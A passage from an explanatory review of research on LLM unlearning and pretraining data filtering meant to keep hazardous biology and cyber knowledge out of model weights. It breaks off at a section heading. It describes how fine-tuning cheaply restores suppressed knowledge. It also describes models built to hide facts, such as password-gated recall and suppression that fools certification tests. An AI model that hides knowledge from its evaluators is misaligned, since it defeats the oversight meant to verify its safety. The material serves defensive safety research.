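Suppose T includes the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980, and V includes the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, 1975. The second date can't be inferred from the first. If the model answers this and most of the other questions in V correctly after retraining on T, the information must already have been in the weights. The test works because unlearning tends to teach one general habit, such as answering certain kinds of questions badly. Training on T undoes that habit for T, and the effect carries over to V.

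Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, and other models gave similar results. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU, and training on every wrong answer to each question. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts but four-choice questions to test for them, so that a method could not succeed merely by making the model worse at multiple-choice questions. Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts; four groups served as T and one as V. To exclude methods that remove facts by damaging the whole model, the main results count only cases in which accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%.

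They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

| Facts | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% with every method |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects | Pretraining | At least 88% with every method |
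| WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, filtered for overlap | Pretraining | At least 88% with every method |
| Random birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Under 35% with gradient difference and wrong answers, high with RMU |

Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the historical years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. In their tests, the RMU model that Li and colleagues released, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, also regained most of its lost accuracy after retraining.

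The birthdays are the exception. In an early version of the paper, retraining recovered them too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays. Once they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the information after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) still contains the broader claim that no method came close to halving accuracy on any dataset, but the paper's corrected figures supersede that claim.

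Some unlearning seems to remove facts, at least those a developer has just added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though this explanation is tentative because they tested only one dataset of this kind. Researchers often teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, so that they know where the facts came from. Success in such an experiment may not carry over to virology that a model learned from thousands of documents in pretraining.

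### The recovery rate does not fall to zero

A recovery rate of 35% sounds as though a third of the knowledge came back. It may mean that almost none did, because a model that has lost every fact still gets some four-choice questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one can only guess, the rate is

0.25 / 0.80 ≈ 0.31

or 31%. The floor is higher when the original model knew less. One can apply the same chance correction as Atil and colleagues, with g as the guessing score:

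corrected recovery = (accuracy of unlearned model − g) / (accuracy of original model − g)

The table applies this to a recovery rate of 88%, for three possible original scores.

| Original accuracy | Recovery rate if everything is gone | Accuracy at a rate of 88% | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 70.4% | 83% |
| 60% | 42% | 52.8% | 79% |
| 40% | 63% | 35.2% | 68% |

The correction barely changes the conclusion about pretrained facts if the original model knew them well, and weakens it somewhat if the model knew them poorly. It changes the birthday result far more. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, a rate under 35% means an accuracy under 35%, or at most about 13% of the knowledge above chance. With two runs of 157 questions each, an individual accuracy is also uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points, so a score in the low thirties is hard to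 distinguish from guessing.

### Whether retraining recovers facts or teaches them

One objection is that retraining may have taught the model the facts in V again. Deeb and Roger checked this on the birthdays by retraining a model that had never learned any of them. Its accuracy on V reached at most 31.2%, close to chance. (This accuracy is unrelated to the 31% floor, which is a ratio.) Random birth years cannot be worked out from one another, which makes this a clean control.

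The test is less clean for real subjects. Deeb and Roger's filter left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, and even unrelated questions can share clues in how people wrote them. For example, retraining on T might teach a model to pick the longest answer, which is enough to score 46% on the full WMDP-Bio. If so, the floor for an original accuracy of 80% would be about 58% instead of 31%. That is still well below 88%, so this shortcut could explain only part of the recovery. The questions about historical years don't have this problem, because their answer options are all four-digit numbers, often only a few years apart.

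A reader of Roger's essay raised a subtler version of the objection. Suppose someone could remove everything about Harry Potter from a model. The remaining weights might still be arranged so that a little training on Harry Potter would restore all of it. The test would then wrongly indicate that the information had been there. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can restore the information, there is little assurance that an attacker couldn't do the same.

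Roger's reply seems right for facts that nobody could guess. If the pattern of what is missing determines that the year is 1948 and not 1949, that pattern contains the information. The objection is stronger for facts that follow from knowledge the model legitimately keeps, but the test leaves those out.

Some evidence comes from experiments without retraining. Shankar and colleagues cite one by Łucki and colleagues on a language model that had unlearned the biology covered by the WMDP benchmark. Changing the model's activations, but not its weights, raised its accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

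### When innocent training brings knowledge back

People other than attackers might also retrain an unlearned model. A company that adapts one for customer service changes the model's weights and may undo the unlearning without noticing. Researchers call it benign relearning when forgotten material returns after training on data that does not contain it.

Earlier work attributed the effect to shared subject matter, so that text about wizards would revive Harry Potter. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more. Their main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model, after fine-tuning on TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They unlearned ten of the authors, then checked whether the model could again give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on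 a certain date. They compared two kinds of further training:

- questions about the same authors in a different form, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
- questions in the same form about different authors, such as the full name of the author born in Taipei on a given day.

With all three unlearning methods, training on questions about different authors recovered more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. In one comparison after gradient ascent, training on the same authors recovered nothing however long it continued, even though those questions contained the forgotten names. Training on questions of the same form about different authors recovered names after a few updates. Those questions did not contain the names, so the names must have come from the weights.

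Yoon and colleagues measured likeness of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer sentence)

By this measure, "1948" and "1949" have a similarity of 0.75. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and those about the same authors averaged 0.23. The measure is crude and ignores meaning, which suits a comparison between form and topic.

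They also re-examined the benchmark behind the older view. Its training sets differed in size, so models had also trained more on the more relevant material. When the amount of training was equal, that material lost most of its advantage in restoring knowledge. Even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much Harry Potter trivia as passages about the characters did. Filler text contains no information about Harry Potter, so the knowledge must have been suppressed in the model rather than removed.

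This fits Deeb and Roger's results. Their T and V questions shared a four-choice format, and in one case training on chemistry restored business knowledge. It also suggests a weakness in their test. If the facts in T had a very different form from those in V, training on T might recover less of V even though the information was still in the weights.

Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the material in many forms before unlearning it, so that the forgetting is not tied to one kind of sentence. In their experiments, this reduced benign relearning and damaged the model's general ability less. Developers who want to protect against accidental recovery have good reason to try it. However, resistance to these particular training sets does not show whether the method removes more information or only hides it from more kinds of question.

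### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Because retraining is slow and changes the model under examination, several research groups have looked for leftover knowledge directly in the activations. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three versions of a language model: the full model, which learned the facts; a reference model trained without them; and the unlearned model. Activation patching means copying activations from one run into another. They copy one layer's activations from the reference model into the full model, at the positions where the full model is about to produce the answer, and record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then repeat this with the unlearned model's activations. If the unlearned model has lost the fact, its activations should lower the log-probability as much as the reference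 model's do.

For each layer l, let Δ_ref be the fall caused by the reference model's activations and Δ_unl the fall caused by the unlearned model's. The score for a fact is

depth = Σ Δ_ref · clip(Δ_unl / Δ_ref, 0, 1) / Σ Δ_ref

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and the sums cover only layers in which Δ_ref is large enough to matter. A depth of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the model looks as though it never learned it.

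One fact in their study was that an invented author wrote historical fiction. The developer had trained the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. Over all layers, the depth was 0.21. The older technique of converting activations into words gave 0.80 for the same fact, which would suggest that most of the knowledge had gone. Unlearning had apparently changed how the activations expressed the fact, so the conversion no longer worked, but the full model's later layers could still use those activations.

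Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 models, half trained with the facts and half without. A model trained without the facts scored higher than one trained with them 97.1% of the time, and a threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. They then scored 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, made with eight methods. When they chose the best version from each method by conventional measures, only two of the eight exceeded 0.77, and RMU's scored 0.67. One of the two, made with UNDIAL, did badly on tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had seen the data.

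Forgetting can also vary with the type of question. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions had an average depth of 0.62, while every other type was below 0.05. An average over the whole model would hide this difference. These results come from a small model and invented facts added by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than pretrained ones, so the low scores are stronger evidence than the high ones. The score also covers only short answers such as names and titles, so a set of laboratory instructions would need a different test.

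Two further studies looked at image classifiers, so they bear on harmful text only by analogy. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used each of twelve methods to make a vision model, ViT-B/16, unlearn a category such as birds. They then restored the bird-related features in its activations using values from the original model. This raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100% after one method that trains on random labels, but accuracy stayed at 0% after a method that resets some layers.

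On this basis, Jang and colleagues describe most methods as suppression, but the high accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it appears. They took the restored features from the original model and amplified them tenfold. High accuracy therefore shows that the remaining layers could still use bird features, but not that the unlearned model was still producing those features itself.

Jang and colleagues' most useful result comes from a model that had not been unlearned. They fine-tuned the general pretrained model again without any bird examples. Its accuracy on birds was 0%, and restoration raised it to between 95.7% and 99.6%. They attribute this to features the model had kept from pretraining. A company that deletes a document from its fine-tuning data and fine-tunes the base model again may also keep whatever that model already held on the subject.

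In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) question the goal of matching a retrained model's outputs. They deleted a fifth of the training data of a small image classifier, ViT-Tiny, and compared eight unlearning methods with full retraining. Methods that scored well on standard measures often left the model with internal features that differed from the retrained model's. When they trained a new final layer on top of each model to identify flowers, the retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy, while the unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%.

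They also constructed a case in which forgetting requires learning something new. The training data contains an easy clue that always works and a harder clue that works for most examples but strongly predicts the wrong answer for a small group, so its effects cancel out. A model trained on all the data doesn't use the harder clue, but a model retrained without the small group relies on it. Unlearning that only erased features could not produce that retrained model. This is a reason not to make true forgetting the goal for dangerous knowledge, since a model could lose every hazardous fact and still differ from a retrained one in ways that don't affect misuse.

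### The limits of certification

A regulator or customer might want a certificate that a model no longer contains certain knowledge. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, examined what such a certificate could be based on. They taught made-up facts to nine small language models of 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a reference model the same way but without the facts to be forgotten. With several random starting points per model, this gave 45 cases and 820 candidate models that had undergone unlearning.

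The first test used fixed pass marks for how well a model kept the other facts and how it behaved after relearning the forgotten ones. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed. But the reference model, which had never seen the forgotten facts, passed in just 1 of the 45 cases, so the pass marks were wrong. Two proper retrainings of the same model often differed by as much as 0.93 nats on a single fact, a factor of about 2.5 in probability, so a certificate of removal can't sensibly require a closer match than that.

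Comparing outputs with those of the reference model can also mislead. Candidates that matched the reference model well on the wordings used in training still assigned much too high a probability to new paraphrases of the forgotten facts. The average gap was 2.82 nats, meaning the probability was about 17 times higher than for facts the model had never learned.

A better test compares facts the model was meant to forget with similar invented facts it never encountered, using new wordings for both. If the model does better on the facts it was meant to forget, it has kept some of that knowledge. This test rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44. However, the test needs enough questions. With 4 forgotten facts and 4 comparison facts, there are only 70 ways to rank the two groups, so even the strongest possible result has a 1 in 70 probability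 of arising by chance. Yang and Yeung were checking up to 20 candidates at a time and required a probability of 1 in 400 or lower to reject any of them, so their first version could not reject any candidate. With 16 comparison facts, the number of rankings rose to 4,845 and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates.

Plain suppression can fool tests that rely on a model's outputs. In one experiment, a model kept its knowledge intact, but an added rule lowered the score of each forbidden answer by a fixed amount. This model passed every output-based test in 12 of the 45 cases. Another disguise, which sent questions about the forgotten subjects to a model that had never learned them, passed the comparison test in 10 cases. Inspecting the suppressed model would have exposed the suppression, and so would retraining it, because it relearns the facts almost immediately. Testers can ask only a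 finite number of questions, and a model can behave perfectly on those and differently on others.

Yang and Yeung also adjusted the pass marks to allow for the variation between retrainings. They then certified 38 candidates in 15 cases and reached no verdict in the other 30 cases. Most of the 38 came from the family of models in which retraining varied most, where the allowance was most lenient. When they applied the strictest allowance to all families, only 4 candidates passed.

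Removal is also hard to test when a model can infer the missing facts. On TOFU, a model retrained without certain authors still predicted the answers about them fairly well, apparently because the dataset's style is so uniform. The comparison test then rejected every candidate, because forgetting those authors could not make the answers as hard to predict as truly unfamiliar ones. The problem is more serious for dangerous biology, where ordinary knowledge of the subject makes some hazardous facts easy to guess, and without a retrained model nobody knows how easy they should be to guess.

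The models were small, the facts were invented, and the methods tested were not designed to deceive. Examining larger models this way would take more compute, because each case needs its own retrained reference model.

A low score on V does not prove that the knowledge is gone, either. Deeb and Roger tried to defeat their own test by building a model that hid facts one at a time. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the information. Accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others, and retraining brought accuracy on the hidden ones back to 83%. The test therefore detected selective hiding in this case, but it might miss a model that hid each fact in a different part of the network.

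Roger worries about a worse case, in which a model reveals its knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted retraining, it could pass the test with the information still in its weights. He doubts that anyone can make a model resist a capable attacker who has the weights, and Deeb and Roger recovered the information from one model designed to withstand fine-tuning. The test is more trustworthy because this protection against fine-tuning doesn't work.

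### Skills, and whether safety needs removal

Skills do not divide neatly into T and V. If a developer wants a model to lose the ability to write code, training it on half of all programming tasks will help with the other half, so an improvement there would not show that the ability had stayed in the weights. Deeb and Roger accept that their test covers only facts. Roger adds that skills depend on facts, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax, and that a developer could in principle make a model unlearn the syntax and test for it.

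Removing knowledge helps limit skills that need specialised information. It does much less to limit troubleshooting an experiment, which draws on general reasoning and a great deal of ordinary biology. Orgad and colleagues' models kept most of their factual knowledge after pruning, so a test on facts would also have missed what pruning did to them. A developer worried about what a model can help people do has to measure that directly, even after a clean result on V.

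Roger names two problems that removing knowledge can't solve. The first is dual-use knowledge, since a model that can help a student with a hacking exercise can help a criminal with a similar task. The second is information that a capable model infers or reads in the prompt. He expects this second problem to grow as models improve.

Removal may be more than safety requires, since suppression might stop a customer who can only type questions, provided it holds. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle but reply that it is hard to measure whether suppression holds. RMU resisted many automated attacks but not the jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. A developer who relies on suppression has to anticipate the attacks that matter, while removal would also protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

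How thoroughly a model must forget depends on what the knowledge is and who can access the weights. Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression adequate against attempts to make a model recite copyrighted text, but they require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. Something close to true forgetting does seem necessary for a model that anyone can download. That standard seems too strict for a model that people can use only through its provider, because unlearning that merely makes extraction slow and unreliable still gives the provider more time to notice an attempt. For such models, Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned version to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security researchers.

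## Keeping harmful knowledge out of the weights during training

To keep harmful knowledge out of the weights, the developer removes the harmful text from the training data before pretraining, and trains a second model on the full data as a reference. The filtered model provides a comparison for unlearned models, which are hard to judge without a model that was never trained on the material.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then applied circuit breaking to the second. They fine-tuned both on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they used as training text unrelated to biology. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge of dangerous biology, while the model trained on filtered text did not improve. The model with circuit breaking must therefore have still had the biology in its weights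 before fine-tuning.

### The filter and the models in Deep Ignorance

The filter has two stages. To build the first, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 scientific papers on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers and list their technical terms. They kept the 6,178 terms for which at least 40% of occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. Software then searched every training document for these terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed at once because they contained fewer than two.

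The remaining documents went to the second stage, a small classifier that judges a text by its content. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the dangerous examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other formats. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

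The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a final stage of pretraining on selected text. The "weak" filter is the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on filtered data repeated some of it.

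| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust version | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

On the cloze version, which hides the answer options, both filtered models score within the range expected from random guessing. They score above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions, but some of these may need only general biology, and others may still be answerable through test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models did worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 percentage points each, so unfamiliarity with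 the format does not explain the gap.

The general tests covered academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, and showed no clear loss. On the cloze test, filtering kept out nearly all of the knowledge the unfiltered model had, but that was a modest amount. The unfiltered model scored only 36%, so the fall to "near chance" is smaller than it sounds. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 46%.

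### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has the weights by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models protected only after pretraining.

An attack on the activations worked better, raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. But it failed on the cloze version, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect it mainly taught the models to exploit the multiple-choice format. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

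The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present that number as the length of an attack their models withstood. However, O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

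They expect good training text to be the harder thing to get. The experimenters already had 24,453 relevant papers from the costly work on WMDP, and those papers are a fairly harmless substitute for truly hazardous material. Someone assembling the hazardous material itself would need expertise to select it, and it is unknown how much material they would need.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection by teaching false facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the dangerous papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that replaced the content with muddled school biology. They mixed these texts into the annealing stage. In one test, the models then learned the real material slightly more slowly, but in others the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores.

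Training on false facts should not teach a model true ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit hints in the questions. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors probably did not form a consistent false picture. Some of the truth may also have survived, since Claude had instructions to leave common knowledge unchanged in the subtler version.

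### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents throws away harmless text when only a few sentences are dangerous, and it misses short dangerous passages in documents that otherwise look harmless. A model can learn from such passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens in the training data. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless proxy for dangerous subjects, because models this small know too little about those subjects for a test to detect whether filtering made a difference.

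Whether a word such as "virus" is medical depends on the words around it, so a list of terms is not enough. Rathi and Radford used an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, whose activations other researchers had split into interpretable features. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that could process the entire training text with little compute.

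The researchers handled the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still receives the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives them. Both methods can reduce medical performance as much as document filtering does, with less damage to performance in biology.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

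slowdown = C / C₀

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. If a model's size and its training text shrink in proportion, computation falls with the square of the size. A slowdown of 7,000 then means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters.

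The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Larger unfiltered models learn more medicine from similar text, while filtered models have little medical text to learn from, so the gap widens. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular pretraining enables access control* (Roland and colleagues, 2026) reported the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A Claude model graded open-ended answers to health questions, and the token-filtered models' answers were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

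### Training against a subject during pretraining

Filtering only removes dangerous text from the training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also trains the model against some of the removed text. It first filters out the documents that a classifier ranks as most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of these documents. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary pretraining kept repairing the damage to the model's other abilities.

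They measured how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical literature, each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures below are in millions of tokens. Here they applied RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject, to the document-filtered models.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
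|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At about 1 billion parameters, suppression raised the requirement to more than 20 times its level under document filtering alone. General performance fell only slightly, although answers to ordinary biology questions became somewhat less probable.

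Glarou and Jaggi point out that the absolute numbers are tiny. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every model reached the target. The 0.10 million tokens that sufficed after filtering alone are about the length of a novel, too little to teach much medicine. But they could teach a model the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which matter a lot when the test is to predict the next word. The 20-fold figure may therefore reflect how fast a model adapts to medical writing more than how fast it learns medical facts.

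Results on medical questions are more relevant to misuse. After a much longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on them than the document-filtered model, but no longer worse than the token-filtered one. Suppression therefore seems to give some protection beyond document filtering, but its advantage over token filtering may not last.

The benefit of token filtering also varies between studies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU. In Glarou and Jaggi's, it took only about 1.5 times as much, though their models were smaller and they compared it with RMU applied on top of filtering.

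### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some already filter the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a related model that learns from genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

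Maiwald and colleagues trained models of this kind, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data that either included viral proteins or had them filtered out. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means both rank the mutations identically. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Filtering therefore prevented most of the improvement on viral proteins, with almost no effect on the others.

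Most of the average loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Filtering barely changed predictions about mutations in influenza viruses and their relatives. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at the rest. This is good evidence that the models' ability with a family depends on having seen its proteins.

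They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. By their most expensive measure, full recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing at 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller models. Larger models learned more from each step but had more to recover, so the total cost still rose with size. It also rose as a share of the cost of pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell in larger language models. It is therefore uncertain whether undoing prevention will become more or less expensive, relative to building the model, as models grow.

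Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so a shortage of data would do little to slow an attacker. The argument that good training text is the hardest thing for an attacker to get may hold for weapons research that few people have seen, but it fails for subjects with large open databases.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Facts are hard to delete from an ordinary model because they are spread over weights that also do other work. A developer can try to avoid this by deciding before training where the dangerous knowledge will go. Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to do so in *Gradient routing* (2024), and Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Roland and colleagues developed related methods. In its simplest form, the usual training rule gets one extra term:

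W_new = W_old − η · m(x) · ∇L(W_old)

During training, a developer can control which weights each text may change. For example, the developer can reserve a block of weights for virology and let texts labelled as virology change only that block. After training, the developer sets the block to zero. The remaining model should resemble one that never trained on the labelled texts.

According to Maiwald and colleagues, an advantage over filtering is that one training run can produce both a public model and a complete one for approved researchers. With filtering, a developer who wants both versions has to train the knowledge into the filtered model later. Rathi and Radford think adding the knowledge later would be reasonably efficient for the developer.

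The method might also tolerate labeling mistakes better than filtering does. Suppose one virology paper is left unlabeled. If the reserved block is active during training on that paper and already predicts it well, little error remains for the other weights to learn from. If a filter misses the same paper, any of the model's weights can learn from it. But this advantage depends on the knowledge staying in the reserved block. As with unlearning, the developer has to test whether the remaining weights still hold the knowledge after the block is deleted. Anyone who copies the weights before the deletion also gets the harmful knowledge.

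### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

Distillation means training a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. An unlearned model may still hold the harmful facts in its weights and only suppress them, and training a fresh student on its outputs comes closer to removing them. According to Rathi and Radford, the student can match a model trained only on harmless data.

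The reason follows from the definition of information used earlier. A student that starts from random weights can learn about a fact only from what it sees in training. If the training texts themselves reveal nothing about the fact Y, then

I(W_student; Y) ≤ I(teacher's outputs; Y)

Knowledge in the teacher model reaches the student only if the teacher's outputs reveal it. Keeping harmful facts out of the teacher's text may not be enough, because students are often trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, and these can reveal a fact that is absent from the text.

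O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Distillation also loses much of the convenience of unlearning, because the developer has to train a new model.

### Absence as the cost of acquisition

All these experiments ask how much training it takes to give a model the knowledge that it lacks. One can write this as

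cost(W) = the least training after which W does as well on the subject as the unfiltered model

Fine-tuning a filtered model on virology papers shows how easily someone can add the missing knowledge. The papers supply the facts, so the model's learning virology from them doesn't show that it knew the subject before. Deeb and Roger's test checks whether the weights already hold a fact. Its retraining text contains nothing about the facts being tested, so any improvement comes from what the weights already held.

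For misuse, the amount of training needed to make harmful knowledge available matters more than where the knowledge comes from. A model whose virology knowledge is suppressed needs little, because brief training on almost anything may bring the knowledge back. A filtered model needs more, but perhaps not much more, because it already has the language, chemistry and general biology that make new virology easy to learn. A network with random weights has no more virology knowledge than the filtered model, but would need far more training to acquire it. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on computing for all their pretraining runs, several thousand times the price of the attack on one of the finished models.

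A model's resistance to learning harmful knowledge does not prove that the knowledge is absent. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models were harder to teach than models that had never trained on the removed documents, so ignorance alone cannot explain their resistance. The suppressed models had trained in reverse on some medical documents, so their weights could carry information about those documents that a purely filtered model lacks, for instance as unusually low probabilities for true statements. Glarou and Jaggi did not test for this, and they leave open whether suppression changes how much medical knowledge remains or only how the model organises it.

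How much filtering hinders attackers depends on their money, data and skill. A state laboratory could easily afford $80 of computing and might already have the data, while a novice might be unable to fine-tune a model at all. Filtering also can't make harmful help harder to get than it is from other sources. If a comparable unfiltered model is free to download, filtering one developer's model protects very little.

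### What filters remove and what they miss

Filtering deletes legitimate knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge. A random sample of the terms O'Brien and colleagues listed includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly", "bioinformatics" and the name of a common laboratory enzyme for copying DNA. The strong filter deletes any document with two such terms. In one test on a mixture of scientific and web documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the dangerous subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues required stronger evidence from the classifier before removing a document, it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed.

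The general tests might not detect the loss. A model could lose much of its knowledge of vaccines and still score well on questions about law, history and everyday objects. O'Brien and colleagues included school and college biology in their tests but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That choice makes sense for their purpose, but doctors and researchers would feel the loss most in those two fields.

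Better filters can reduce the damage. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier throughout training, the model still scored 25.74% on the cloze questions, close to chance, and did slightly better on general tests than under the strong filter. They regard the remaining errors as an engineering problem. But even with a better classifier, someone still has to choose which use matters more when a text is both useful and dangerous.

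Filters also let dangerous text through. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but those documents came largely from the same sources as the papers used to build the list. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, because a large model can learn ordinary subjects from what remains, but performance on those subjects fell somewhat.

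It is unclear how well filtering will work for the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that its benefits might reverse at some size, once models can learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through. The language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters. The largest had far less training than commercial models, and the others learned about medicine instead of weapons. O'Brien and colleagues could not show that filtering works on a model that would otherwise have been dangerous, because none of their models would have been dangerous without it.

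A capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed from the data it permits. Maiwald and colleagues found a hint of this when they fine-tuned a filtered protein model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions about viral mutations improved, closing 63% of the gap to an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained when both were fine-tuned.

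(Filtering governs only what the weights learn. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous facts when a document in the context supplied them.)

### Harms that do not depend on facts

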